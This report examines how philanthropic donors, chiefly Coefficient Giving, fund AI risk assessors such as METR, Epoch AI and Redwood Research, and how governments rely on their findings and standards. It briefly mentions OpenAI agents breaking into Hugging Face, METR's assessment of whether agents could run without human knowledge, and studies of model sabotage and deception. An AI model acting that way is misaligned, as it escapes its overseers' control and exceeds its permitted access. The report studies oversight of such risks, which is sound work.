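# Philanthropic Funding of AI Risk Assessors and Government Use of Their Safety Standards

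## Who assesses AI risk, who pays them, and how standards reach governments

A small number of private organisations test the most capable artificial intelligence systems for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or software agents that escape their operators' control. Many are nonprofits funded by foundations and wealthy individuals. These organisations publish findings and draft rules for safe practice, and governments with few AI experts of their own increasingly use both. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits by outside evaluators. Critics object that relying on donor-funded organisations gives donors a say in public policy without voters' consent.

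OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An assessor is an outside organisation that judges the risks of a developer's models or the safeguards around them. Journalists and officials also use "evaluator" and "auditor", often for the same organisations, although "evaluation" and "audit" properly mean different things.

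### Evaluations, risk assessments, audits and standards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation operating it. It defines verification more narrowly, as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. It uses "assessment" for work that involves either or both.

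MirrorCode, an evaluation by the nonprofits METR and Epoch AI, tests whether an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer over many steps) can recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can now finish versions that would take a person weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The result measures a skill, but a benchmark score cannot establish how much danger follows from that skill.

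A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, based on tests, documents and interviews. In 2026 METR examined whether AI agents inside four developers could set themselves running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a minimal scale, but that they could not hide a large operation from a company actively looking for one. No single test yields a conclusion like that, so assessors have to weigh benchmark scores against private information about how the companies use their models. That judgement leaves more room for bias than scoring a test does.

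Outsiders can also review a developer's methods without running tests themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists such reviews as one of three kinds of outside work the company uses, along with independent evaluations and probing by subject-matter experts.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. Their example of an early audit is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR read the unredacted text, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues place this review at the lowest of four levels of assurance and think that auditing in their full sense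 does not exist yet. METR has also been wary of the word "auditing". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* offers support to "government or other auditors" who want to use METR's test protocols.

A safety standard is a written set of requirements or methods for checking a developer or an assessor. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, has a standard for assessors called AEF-1. Requirement 2.3 of AEF-1 obliges them to publish and implement a policy on conflicts of interest, according to the *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit assessor. Anyone can look up whether an assessor has published one. Developers have similar documents, called safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that trigger particular safeguards, but each developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it.

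### The main kinds of assessor

Donor-funded nonprofits do much of the best-known work. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Epoch AI gathers data on where AI is heading and builds difficult tests, including a mathematics benchmark it developed with OpenAI. It relies mainly on donors, though Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists paid or collaborative work with Google DeepMind, xAI and the British government. Redwood Research works on AI control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) describes Redwood as dependent on philanthropic money. SaferAI, a French nonprofit,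 grades the safety frameworks that developers publish. It can do most of this from public documents, so it depends less on developers' permission than the other three do.

Policy research institutes worked on other subjects before they took up AI. RAND, the largest of them in this field, began in the 1940s as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and is now a nonprofit that advises policymakers on subjects from defence to health. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announces a grant shared by METR and RAND to build tests for dangerous capabilities, and describes RAND's AI evaluations as dealing mainly with misuse by people. Officials already read RAND's work on other subjects, so its AI findings reach government more easily than those of a young nonprofit.

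Commercial firms sell assessments, sometimes to the company whose model they test. Irregular, a security firm, has tested the hacking skills of OpenAI's models. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many existing evaluations take a "performance-only view". An arrangement is "developer-pays" when the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, defends this arrangement in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), where it argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries.

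Government institutes are the newest kind of AI risk assessor. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Christina Knight told Lawfare that the American institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues say those tests found safety problems that developers then fixed.

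Taxpayers rather than donors fund these institutes, but the institutes have ties to the nonprofits. METR receives financial support from the British institute and belongs to the American institute's consortium. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models.

Private assessors of every kind work largely on terms that developers set. Most can only question a model and read its answers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that some now have days for their tests, down from weeks. A few now work as embedded assessors, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced such a programme with four organisations in November 2026, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access was much narrower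 than its chief executive had promised.

### The donors

The grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving has been the field's largest donor for most of the field's history. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. It had by then funded AI safety work for two years.

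On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, saying it wanted to serve many donors instead of mainly one couple. It turned its programme areas into funds that outside donors can join, and reported that donors other than Good Ventures had supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* states that its approach stayed the same. References to Open Philanthropy in older documents therefore mean the same grantmaker, with the same principal donors.

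The grantmaker's founders and early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some of the movement's members took the idea of dangerous AI seriously long before most politicians did. TNW notes that sympathy for effective altruism put the grantmaker years ahead on AI safety and also made it a target.

AI risk assessors also have funders other than Coefficient. The supporters METR names include the Audacious Project (a scheme at the conference organisation TED that pools large gifts), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Coefficient. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given to Epoch AI. Some money also passes through pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who gave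 it.

A newer source of funding is the wealth of AI companies' founders and staff. TNW reported that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Transluce accepts personal gifts from developers' employees and publishes the proportion, while METR refuses such gifts.

### Why philanthropy came first

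Developers were the obvious candidates to pay for assessments of AI risk. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes the AI auditor Rumman Chowdhury, who said at a 2024 workshop that companies assessing their own systems "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring an outside assessor solves only part of the problem. There are few frontier developers, so an assessor who lives on their fees can hardly afford to lose one, and readers will wonder whether this influenced a favourable report, even if the report is correct.

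METR chose to take no money from AI companies and to rely on what its *Why donate?* calls "a wide range of independent donors". It was still not fully independent of the companies, because they give it free use of their models, which is worth a good deal. METR's head, Barnes, conceded in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", giving as examples this free access and its openness, at the time, to gifts from individual lab employees.

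Governments, the other candidate, could pay for assessments without any commercial stake in the result, but they lacked people and access. Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier models change quickly, that testing them takes deep specialisation and sustained access to private data, and that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise. In the interview that TNW summarised, Berger similarly argued that government moves more slowly than philanthropy and that the state institutes in Britain and America have had trouble retaining staff.

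A company that advances AI collects the reward soon and for itself, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. Coefficient Giving infers from these incentives that competing companies will spend too little on safety, and it considers filling that gap a classic role for philanthropy.

All of this comes from interested parties. Berger runs a grantmaker, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and SaferAI. The point about government staffing is still plausible, but it explains why donors found the field open to them, not whether their money is neutral. Some people in power doubt that it is. Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing safety groups as too close to the top AI companies, and that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism.

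### From a donation to a government's decision

If a donation affects policy through an assessor, it does so in four steps. First, a donor gives the assessor money. Second, the money supports work on some questions and not on others. Third, the work produces findings, and perhaps methods or draft standards. Finally, a government relies on this work by citing a finding, taking the assessor's advice or writing a standard into law.

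METR describes itself as a donor-funded organization that has chosen to study loss of control over AI agents. It says it developed an early scheme in which developers plan stronger safeguards as their models' measured abilities increase, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. It also says it now gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

All of this could have happened without any donor having a troubling influence. Funder influence is a difference in findings, standards or policy compared with what would have happened if nobody had paid, or if someone else had. These two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose a foundation pays a team to test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and the team finds that it can. The foundation made a difference, because there would be no finding if nobody had paid. But the finding might have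 been identical if a government had paid the same team for the same test. Donors nearly always have influence by the first comparison, since they give in order to make a difference. The charge that a particular donor's money has distorted the results depends on the second, and nobody can observe what would have happened with a different funder.

A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or professional stake that could bias an assessor's judgement. METR tells its staff to imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and to ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies that test to the whole field, arguing that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities behind the assessors. In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*,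 Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1 allows an assessor's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These are reasons for public distrust, which matters if assessors are to do a public job, but they are not yet evidence that any finding would have been different without these ties.

A funder can influence both what assessors conclude and which questions they study. It affects conclusions when, for example, an assessor softens or buries a result to keep a grant. It can affect the choice of questions without putting pressure on anyone. A foundation that worries about engineered pathogens but not about biased hiring software will pay people who study pathogens, and all of them may report honestly. This is a selection effect, meaning influence that comes from a funder's choice of whom and what to support, without asking anyone to change a finding. Selection can also affect conclusions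 if a funder prefers researchers who already expect a catastrophe to those who doubt it.

Assessors' funding rules mostly protect their findings from funders' influence. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over what it publishes. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and also money that would forbid areas of inquiry. Neither rule affects a funder's original decision about what to support. Coefficient Giving, a funder, calls the choice of causes the most important one a philanthropist makes.

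Assessors focus on a fairly narrow set of risks. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers share private information with assessors, the resulting work mostly covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers and deception by models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people. Donors may have contributed to this focus, but developers and security agencies have their own reasons to worry about weapons and hacking, and might have paid for work on much the same risks.

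## How funding could bend an assessment: the theoretical arguments

Donors may have steered AI risk assessors towards studying weapons and hacking, but critics who call assessments distorted usually mean more than that. They may mean that a donor pressures an assessor, that an assessor's staff worry about their next grant, that donors and assessors mix with the same people, that the donor owns part of the industry, or that the donor picked assessors who already agreed. These claims rest on different assumptions and need different evidence, and a rule that addresses one problem may do nothing about the others.

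### Pressure, fear, friendship and shares

The crudest way a funder could bend an assessment is to ask the assessor to soften or drop a draft it dislikes. The funder would have to learn of the result before publication, care enough to risk a scandal, and provide money that the assessor cannot easily replace. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings points out in a 2022 interview published by the Prindle Institute for Ethics that one very rich donor bargaining with one recipient can set conditions and check that the recipient keeps them, which small donors rarely do. Evidence of pressure might be a contract clause giving the funder a right of review, a draft that changed after the funder commented, or an employee willing to talk. Epoch AI and Transluce have rules on editorial control that are meant to prevent this kind of influence.

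Staff may also soften a result without being asked, because they are worried about next year's grant. They need only depend on a few funders and think they know what those funders want to hear. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) describes how such a belief could arise. Drug companies paid the heart researcher Robert Winkle to study drugs for irregular heartbeats. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled the contracts. Other researchers could infer that unwelcome findings would lose them funding. Such softening is hard to prove, since a result that nobody writes up leaves no record, but one could have assessors with one donor and assessors with many donors test the same model, and compare their reports.

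Fear of displeasing the people it depends on could push an AI risk assessor to overstate or understate the danger. A donor who worries about AI might be disappointed by a reassuring report, and so might the assessor's own staff, whose jobs depend on the danger being worth measuring. The developer that grants access to the model would welcome one, but these opposing pressures may not cancel out.

Friendship and shared beliefs could bias an assessment even if nobody thinks about money. If grant officers and assessors come from the same movement, read the same writers and hire each other's friends, they may find the same arguments convincing and fail to ask questions that an outsider would ask. One could test this by giving the same evidence to competent people outside the circle and seeing whether they reach a different judgement. Even if they do, the funding may not be the cause, because people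 who agreed before the first grant might have written the same report on a government salary.

Rules do not manage this kind of tie well. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss government-licensed private assessors of AI systems in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but they find political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain, and leave those to further research.

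A donor who owns shares in an AI company, as in the case Bak-Coleman objects to, has a motive to influence assessments. The donor still needs a way to do so, whether by pressuring the assessor, through the assessor's fear of displeasing the donor, or by choosing which assessors to fund. The direction of the influence is again uncertain, because a shareholder gains from a favorable report on the company, from a harsh report on its rivals, and perhaps from rules that only large companies can afford to follow. One sign of influence would be an assessor judging the company's models more leniently than other assessors do. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators should step aside if they or their immediate family directly hold equity in the company under evaluation, but that rule does not cover equity held by an evaluator's donor.

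### Twenty honest teams

Donors' selection of which assessors to fund can bend assessments even without pressure, fear or shareholdings. Suppose 20 honest, competent teams use different methods to estimate the chance that an AI system will cause some disaster. Their estimates are 1 percent, 2 percent and so on up to 20 percent, with a mean of 10.5 percent. A donor who is more convinced by the methods that give higher estimates funds the five teams with the highest ones. The other fifteen run out of money and publish nothing. Officials then read only estimates of 16 to 20 percent, which average 18 percent.

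No team has changed its estimate, and every team would pass the usual conflict-of-interest rules. Nobody holds shares in a developer, the donor has no editorial control, and each funded team publishes what it found and names its funder. An auditor could check every line of the five reports and find nothing to correct, because the distortion comes from the absence of reports by the other fifteen teams. Disclosing the grants would help officials only if they also knew which teams had applied and what those teams thought. Those details would make the selection obvious, since a donor choosing five teams at random would pick these five once in 15,504 draws.

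The donor's selection certainly makes officials think that experts agree more than they do, and that expert estimates centre on a different number. Whether it also misleads officials about the risk itself depends on the true risk. If that is 18 percent, the donor has good judgement and officials are better informed than they would be by an average of the whole field, but if it is 4 percent, they are much worse informed.

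If a second donor prefers the methods that give lower estimates and funds the five lowest teams, with estimates of 1 to 5 percent, the average of the ten reports returns to 10.5 percent. This works only if the two donors have equal budgets. If the second donor can afford only the two lowest teams, the average of the seven reports is still 13.3 percent. Even with equal budgets, officials hear nothing from the ten teams between 6 and 15 percent, so a field with evenly spread opinions looks split into two opposing groups. If the second donor instead chose at random five of the fifteen teams that the first donor did not fund, the expected average of the ten reports would fall to 13 percent, and officials would probably hear from some of the teams in the middle.

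### Holman and Bruner's model

The donor in this example chooses once. The philosophers Holman and Bruner asked what happens when a funder keeps choosing researchers, and those researchers train their successors. They adapted a model by Kevin Zollman in which researchers choose repeatedly between two treatments, A and B. In their simulations, A succeeds 50 percent of the time and B 45 percent, but the 20 researchers do not know this. Every round, each researcher uses the treatment they believe is better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of colleagues in their network.

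Holman and Bruner added differences in productivity. Each researcher starts with between 50 and 100 trials per round. They also added differences in method, since two researchers giving the same drug may disagree about what counts as a success. Researcher i therefore has a personal success rate for B, written p_B(i), which the model draws from a normal distribution around the true rate p_B with variance σ². The same goes for A. Finally, in each round there is a 2 percent chance that one researcher leaves. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher k with probability

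E_k / ΣE_n

where E_k is the number of trials k runs per round and the sum covers everyone the newcomer could learn from. Prolific researchers therefore pass on their methods more often.

Then comes the funder. B is now a company's drug and A is leaving the patient untreated, which is in fact better. The company funds every researcher for whom

p_B(i) > p_B + T

and each grant adds F trials per round. With T at 0.03, a researcher qualifies if his or her method makes the drug look successful more than 48 percent of the time. The money does not affect how anyone interprets results.

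A rough calculation shows why it still matters. If each of the 20 researchers runs 75 trials, any five of them together have a 25 percent chance of training the next newcomer. If the company gives five of them 100 extra trials each, those five run 875 of the 2,000 trials, and their chance rises to about 44 percent. They also supply more of the data that everyone else learns from.

In the simulations, even small grants made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger grants made it less likely still. When methods did not vary (σ² = 0), the company had no effect because it had no favourable methods to choose from. When methods did vary, many runs without any funding also ended with everyone using the worse treatment, so the company's funding was not the only cause of that outcome.

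The model was based on the real case of the drugs that Winkle studied. A cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard wanted to test them by counting deaths. Winkle and Joel Morganroth measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks instead of years. Companies funded the quicker method and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should judge such drugs. Morganroth had held the same views before the companies became involved. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs sharply raised patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

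Independent funding did not always help in Holman and Bruner's model. When they added a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, the bias got worse, because the company's grants had already made its favourites productive. The agency did help when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a real agency could do this, because researchers' disclosures are too unreliable.

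Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also object that no real funder knows in advance how each researcher's experiments will turn out. In their own model, with 100 scientists, the company starts without this knowledge and learns by trial and error whom to fund. It could still disrupt the consensus, and when the scientists' methods varied widely, it could move them to the wrong conclusion. When a second funder gave money at random, methods had to vary more before the company could do this. They caution that their model is far simpler than real science.

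AI risk assessment plausibly meets the three conditions Holman and Bruner name: a diversity of views, a system that rewards merit, and a funder able to give selectively. There is no settled way to get from test results to a probability of disaster, productive teams attract staff and invitations to advise governments, and donors choose their grantees. The funder need not intend any bias. A donor who only asks whether a team takes catastrophic risk seriously will tend to pick teams with high estimates.

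The comparison with drug companies is weaker in one respect. A drug company profits from one particular answer, and Holman and Bruner stipulate that this answer is false, but nobody can stipulate that a donor's fear of AI is mistaken. However, a trial that counted deaths offered a way to correct the error in the drug case, and AI risk partly lacks such a test. Assessors can check a forecast that a model will soon write working malware against what models do next year, but they cannot run a trial on a catastrophe that has never happened, so a mistaken consensus about one could last much longer.

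Another possible remedy is to narrow the range of methods. Beyermann's *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* argues that drug approval rules limit industry's influence on research by limiting the diversity of methods. A common standard for AI assessments could do the same, but it matters who writes it. If only the five most pessimistic teams have the staff to draft a standard, everyone will end up using their methods.

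### The democratic objection and the discovery defence

Even if the donor was right and 18 percent is the true figure, Saunders-Hastings would still see a problem. *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) argues that philanthropy can harm democracy even while doing good, because it gives donors control over outcomes that citizens should decide together, and because it can be paternalistic, with recipients expected to defer to the donor's idea of what is good for them. As an example of the first harm, she cites the Gates Foundation's offer to pay for American states' applications for federal education grants if the states adopted its reform priorities. No official took a bribe, and the foundation may have meant well. *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) makes the more general argument that elite influence can be undemocratic even when its motives are public-spirited and it bypasses formal political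 institutions.

For AI, the objection is strongest where an assessment involves a value judgment. Donors have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much risk to tolerate that a model will help a novice make a pathogen, or whether officials should worry about that more than about unfair hiring software. Whether the model can provide such help is a factual question, which voters have no special claim to answer. A safety standard usually covers both kinds of question.

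In *The Tyranny of Generosity*, an exchange of book reviews with Saunders-Hastings, the political philosopher Theodore Lechterman asks how anyone can call a donor's control undemocratic without first saying which matters are public. He suggests that American voters, by not demanding a larger state role in schools or hospitals, may have accepted what donors do there. Saunders-Hastings replies that the public has to decide what counts as a public matter, and that one cannot dismiss the complaints of affected communities by pointing to national elections. On this view, a minister's decision to rely on a donor-funded assessor matters, but does not settle whether the donor's control is undemocratic.

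She also allows an exception that might cover much of AI safety. Boesch (2024), in *Private virtues, public vices*, quotes her as accepting elite giving as a "countervailing force to other, more powerful undemocratic influences". AI developers are far richer than any assessor and have their own ways of reaching politicians. If donor-funded groups mainly offset that influence, removing the donors would leave fewer people with influence over policy. The exception is weaker if the donors also invest in the developers.

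Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, has a similar worry but is friendlier to foundations. In *Rob Reich Responds* (2018), a reply to reviewers of his book *Just Giving*, he takes political equality to mean that all citizens have an equal opportunity to wield political influence. Big philanthropy plainly violates this. Reich defends foundations with what he calls the discovery argument, which Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) reproduces. Companies must satisfy customers and politicians must face elections, so neither will reliably pay for risky social experiments with distant benefits. Foundations can wait because they answer to neither customers nor voters, so their lack of accountability, normally the main complaint against them, is useful here.

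Early AI safety work, which promised little commercial or electoral reward, fits this description closely. The argument justifies experiments, but it less clearly justifies a permanent role in government. Reich's test, in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, is whether a foundation's innovations "come to win the approval of citizens and public officials". A donor-funded standard meets that test if a parliament debates and adopts it, but arguably not if agency staff copy it because they have no other standard available. Reich says he does not know whether foundations in practice do enough discovery to earn their tax subsidies.

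Saunders-Hastings accepts that discovery is valuable but denies that it must be left to the rich. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, she proposes that government tax philanthropists more and offer the proceeds, in grants of $10 million or $50 million, to anyone with a good proposal. A jury or a lottery would choose the winners. Reich answers that public science agencies already do something similar and that politicians interfere with them, citing a Senate vote to cut off nearly all federal funding for political science research. Her lottery has another advantage, which neither of them was discussing, because it is close to the random funder that counteracted selection in Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulations. However, most real lottery schemes first screen proposals for quality, and the screeners could reintroduce the bias.

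In the Prindle interview, she also proposes limiting the tax deduction to gifts without conditions. That would reduce direct pressure on assessors, but it would not help in the case of the 20 teams, whose donor attached no conditions.

Foundations might also act as checks on one another, which is partly why Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* values independent foundations. This requires a second donor with comparable money and different views, but AI safety had one dominant donor for most of its history.

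### Does capture theory fit donors who want stricter rules?

Critics of donor-funded assessors sometimes say that the assessors have "captured" policy, a term from economics. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies each stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they organise, lobby and supply officials with information. Millions of consumers bear the cost, but each loses too little to bother fighting.

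Stigler's theory, read literally, predicts that the companies facing strict rules will get their way, not the donors. The cost of those rules falls on a few rich companies with every reason to resist, while someone who pays for work on preventing an AI catastrophe gains no more from success than anybody else does. The theory also gives donors a respectable role, which is to pay for the organising that the public will not do for itself. *Policy Plutocrats* (2016), a study of almost 200 leading American philanthropists, found that more than half had serious policy ambitions, and noted that such donors also subsidise groups that speak for unorganised publics.

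The theory fits better if the donor owns shares in a large developer. Compliance costs do not grow in proportion to a company's size. A $2 million yearly audit would barely affect a developer with $50 billion in revenue but could kill a start-up with $3 million, so a strict rule can protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers who wanted liquor shops closed on Sundays and the illegal sellers who profited from the closures. A donor can likewise support a strict rule sincerely while someone else profits from it. Researchers can look for evidence of this pattern in the details of a rule, such as whether it exempts small developers, and in which companies lobby for it.

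Kalkar and colleagues warn of both "industry and ideological capture." Ideological capture has little to do with profit. It can happen because officials without their own experts must trust outside ones. This is a real weakness, but without a narrower test, "capture" could cover any official persuaded by an expert. Officials are ideologically captured if they keep following the donor-funded view after good contrary evidence has reached them, or if they have arranged their advice so that such evidence never reaches them.

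## What grant records and funding disclosures show

Applying these theories to real assessors requires knowing who funds them. Public records show that one grantmaker supplies most of the known donations to several well-known organisations. The records are much less clear about who funds METR, which critics have singled out for its ties to effective altruism.

### Four kinds of record

Some grantmakers publish a database of their grants. A typical entry records that Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million over 18 months to Redwood Research for general support, following an earlier grant in 2021. Entries like this do not list rejected applicants, so the database would not show that a donor had picked five teams out of 20.

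American nonprofits also file a yearly tax return, Form 990. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's return, explains that only organisations with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may file a shorter form. Form 990 separates donations from fees and investment income, so it shows whether an assessor sells its services, but the public version does not name the donors.

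Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which lists each grant and many of the foundation's investments. Tracing an assessor's donors therefore means reading the returns of foundations that might have funded it. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 also names Dustin Moskovitz as the source of $1.91 billion in new funding.

Tax returns appear late. Good Ventures signed that return on 15 May 2024, so a grant made in July 2022 could have stayed off the tax record for 22 months. The newest METR return on ProPublica covers 2024, and the records on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page end in June 2024, when the foundation held $7.94 billion.

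Assessors' own funding pages are more current, but each assessor decides what to include. Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more up to October 2026, nearly all with amounts. METR names many donors but gives no amounts.

A single year's tax return can also be misleading. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article critical of how narrow the field's funding is, points out that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Timing may explain part of that fall, because a nonprofit can book a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. In November 2025, Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That is about 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024.

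### The largest known donors

The table lists the largest known donors to five organisations that assess AI or do closely related work, and to Resolution, a new research group. Resolution studies how to make very capable AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It does not assess AI, but it is included because its grant shows how large donations in the field have become. The figures for Resolution come from its announcement, *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Those for RAND come from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, its 2025 successor *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, and an Open Philanthropy entry for the gift in between. Two amounts come from Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* and *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. Longterm Wiki compiles grant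 data from elsewhere, so these amounts are less certain than those in funders' own records.

| Organisation | Largest known donor | Amount and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $22.7 million, October 2026; $8.5 million, April 2025; $6.9 million, April 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | $36 million, November 2025 | Smith |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy | $28.7 million over three years, September 2025 | Longterm Wiki |
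| RAND | Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy | $5.5 million, April 2023; $2.5 million, July 2024; $2.5 million, May 2025 | Good Ventures; Open Philanthropy |
| METR | Audacious Project | No amount on METR's funding page | METR |
| METR | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $120,000 plus a matching pledge of $428,000, 2025 | Longterm Wiki |
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional, 2026 | Resolution |

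Coefficient's listed grants to Epoch AI since June 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96 percent of all the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is lower because Epoch also does paid work, but Epoch does not publish its earnings from that work.

Counting an organisation's funders can make it look more independent than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) covers commitments made in 2025 to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI trustworthy. It names several principal supporters, but the one grant in the table could account for nearly all of the money. Another of the supporters, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is itself a large recipient of Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Good Ventures paid Georgetown $17.9 million for the center in the year to June 2023.

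Open Philanthropy left its gifts to RAND to the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, rather than paying for any particular assessment. He put the money into training in technology policy, a research fund and, in 2025, a centre for China studies and RAND's graduate school. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work, including in the White House. It chose whom to fund but attached almost no conditions. The three gifts total $10.5 million, but the foundation's return for the year to June 2023 also lists five pledges of general support to RAND totalling $23.8 million. Because "general support" could cover almost anything, the return does not show how much of this went to work on AI, or how far the pledges overlap with the announced gifts.

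Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Coefficient is its only funder for now, and the $52 million is conditional on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Its cofounder and chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to 80,000 Hours. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. A donor can now hire away a government's senior experts, at least indirectly, by funding organisations that pay better. Resolution will also pass on a small part of the grant to other researchers, which will add a step to tracing where the money goes.

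The assessments themselves show the same concentration of funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. The developers did 68 percent of these evaluations themselves. Funding for the outside evaluations comes from a small set of recurring foundations, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. This is weak evidence of a problem, because donors never choose at random, and a young field with few specialists would have concentrated funding even if every donor had excellent judgement.

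Donors have certainly affected how much evaluation gets done. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* summarises an analysis which found that 68 percent of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in recorded grants for technical AI safety in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. Alexander Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This establishes that the funding made a difference compared with no funding, but not whether the findings would have been different under another funder.

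### Tracing METR's money

METR's tax return for 2024 shows $13.6 million in revenue, 99.7 percent of it from donations. METR spent $8.2 million and ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough to cover about eight months of spending at that rate, so it could not have ignored its donors' wishes for long.

METR also thanks the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Astralis Foundation and individual donors including the software founder Dylan Field. It receives money from two pooled funds, which collect contributions from many donors and have a manager who chooses the recipients. Longview Philanthropy runs one, and the German organisation Effektiv Spenden runs the other. METR's funding page gives no amount for the UK AI Security Institute's support or for the European AI Office contract, which pays for advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

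A developer could have financial influence over METR through its own fees or gifts, its employees' donations, or donors who own its shares.

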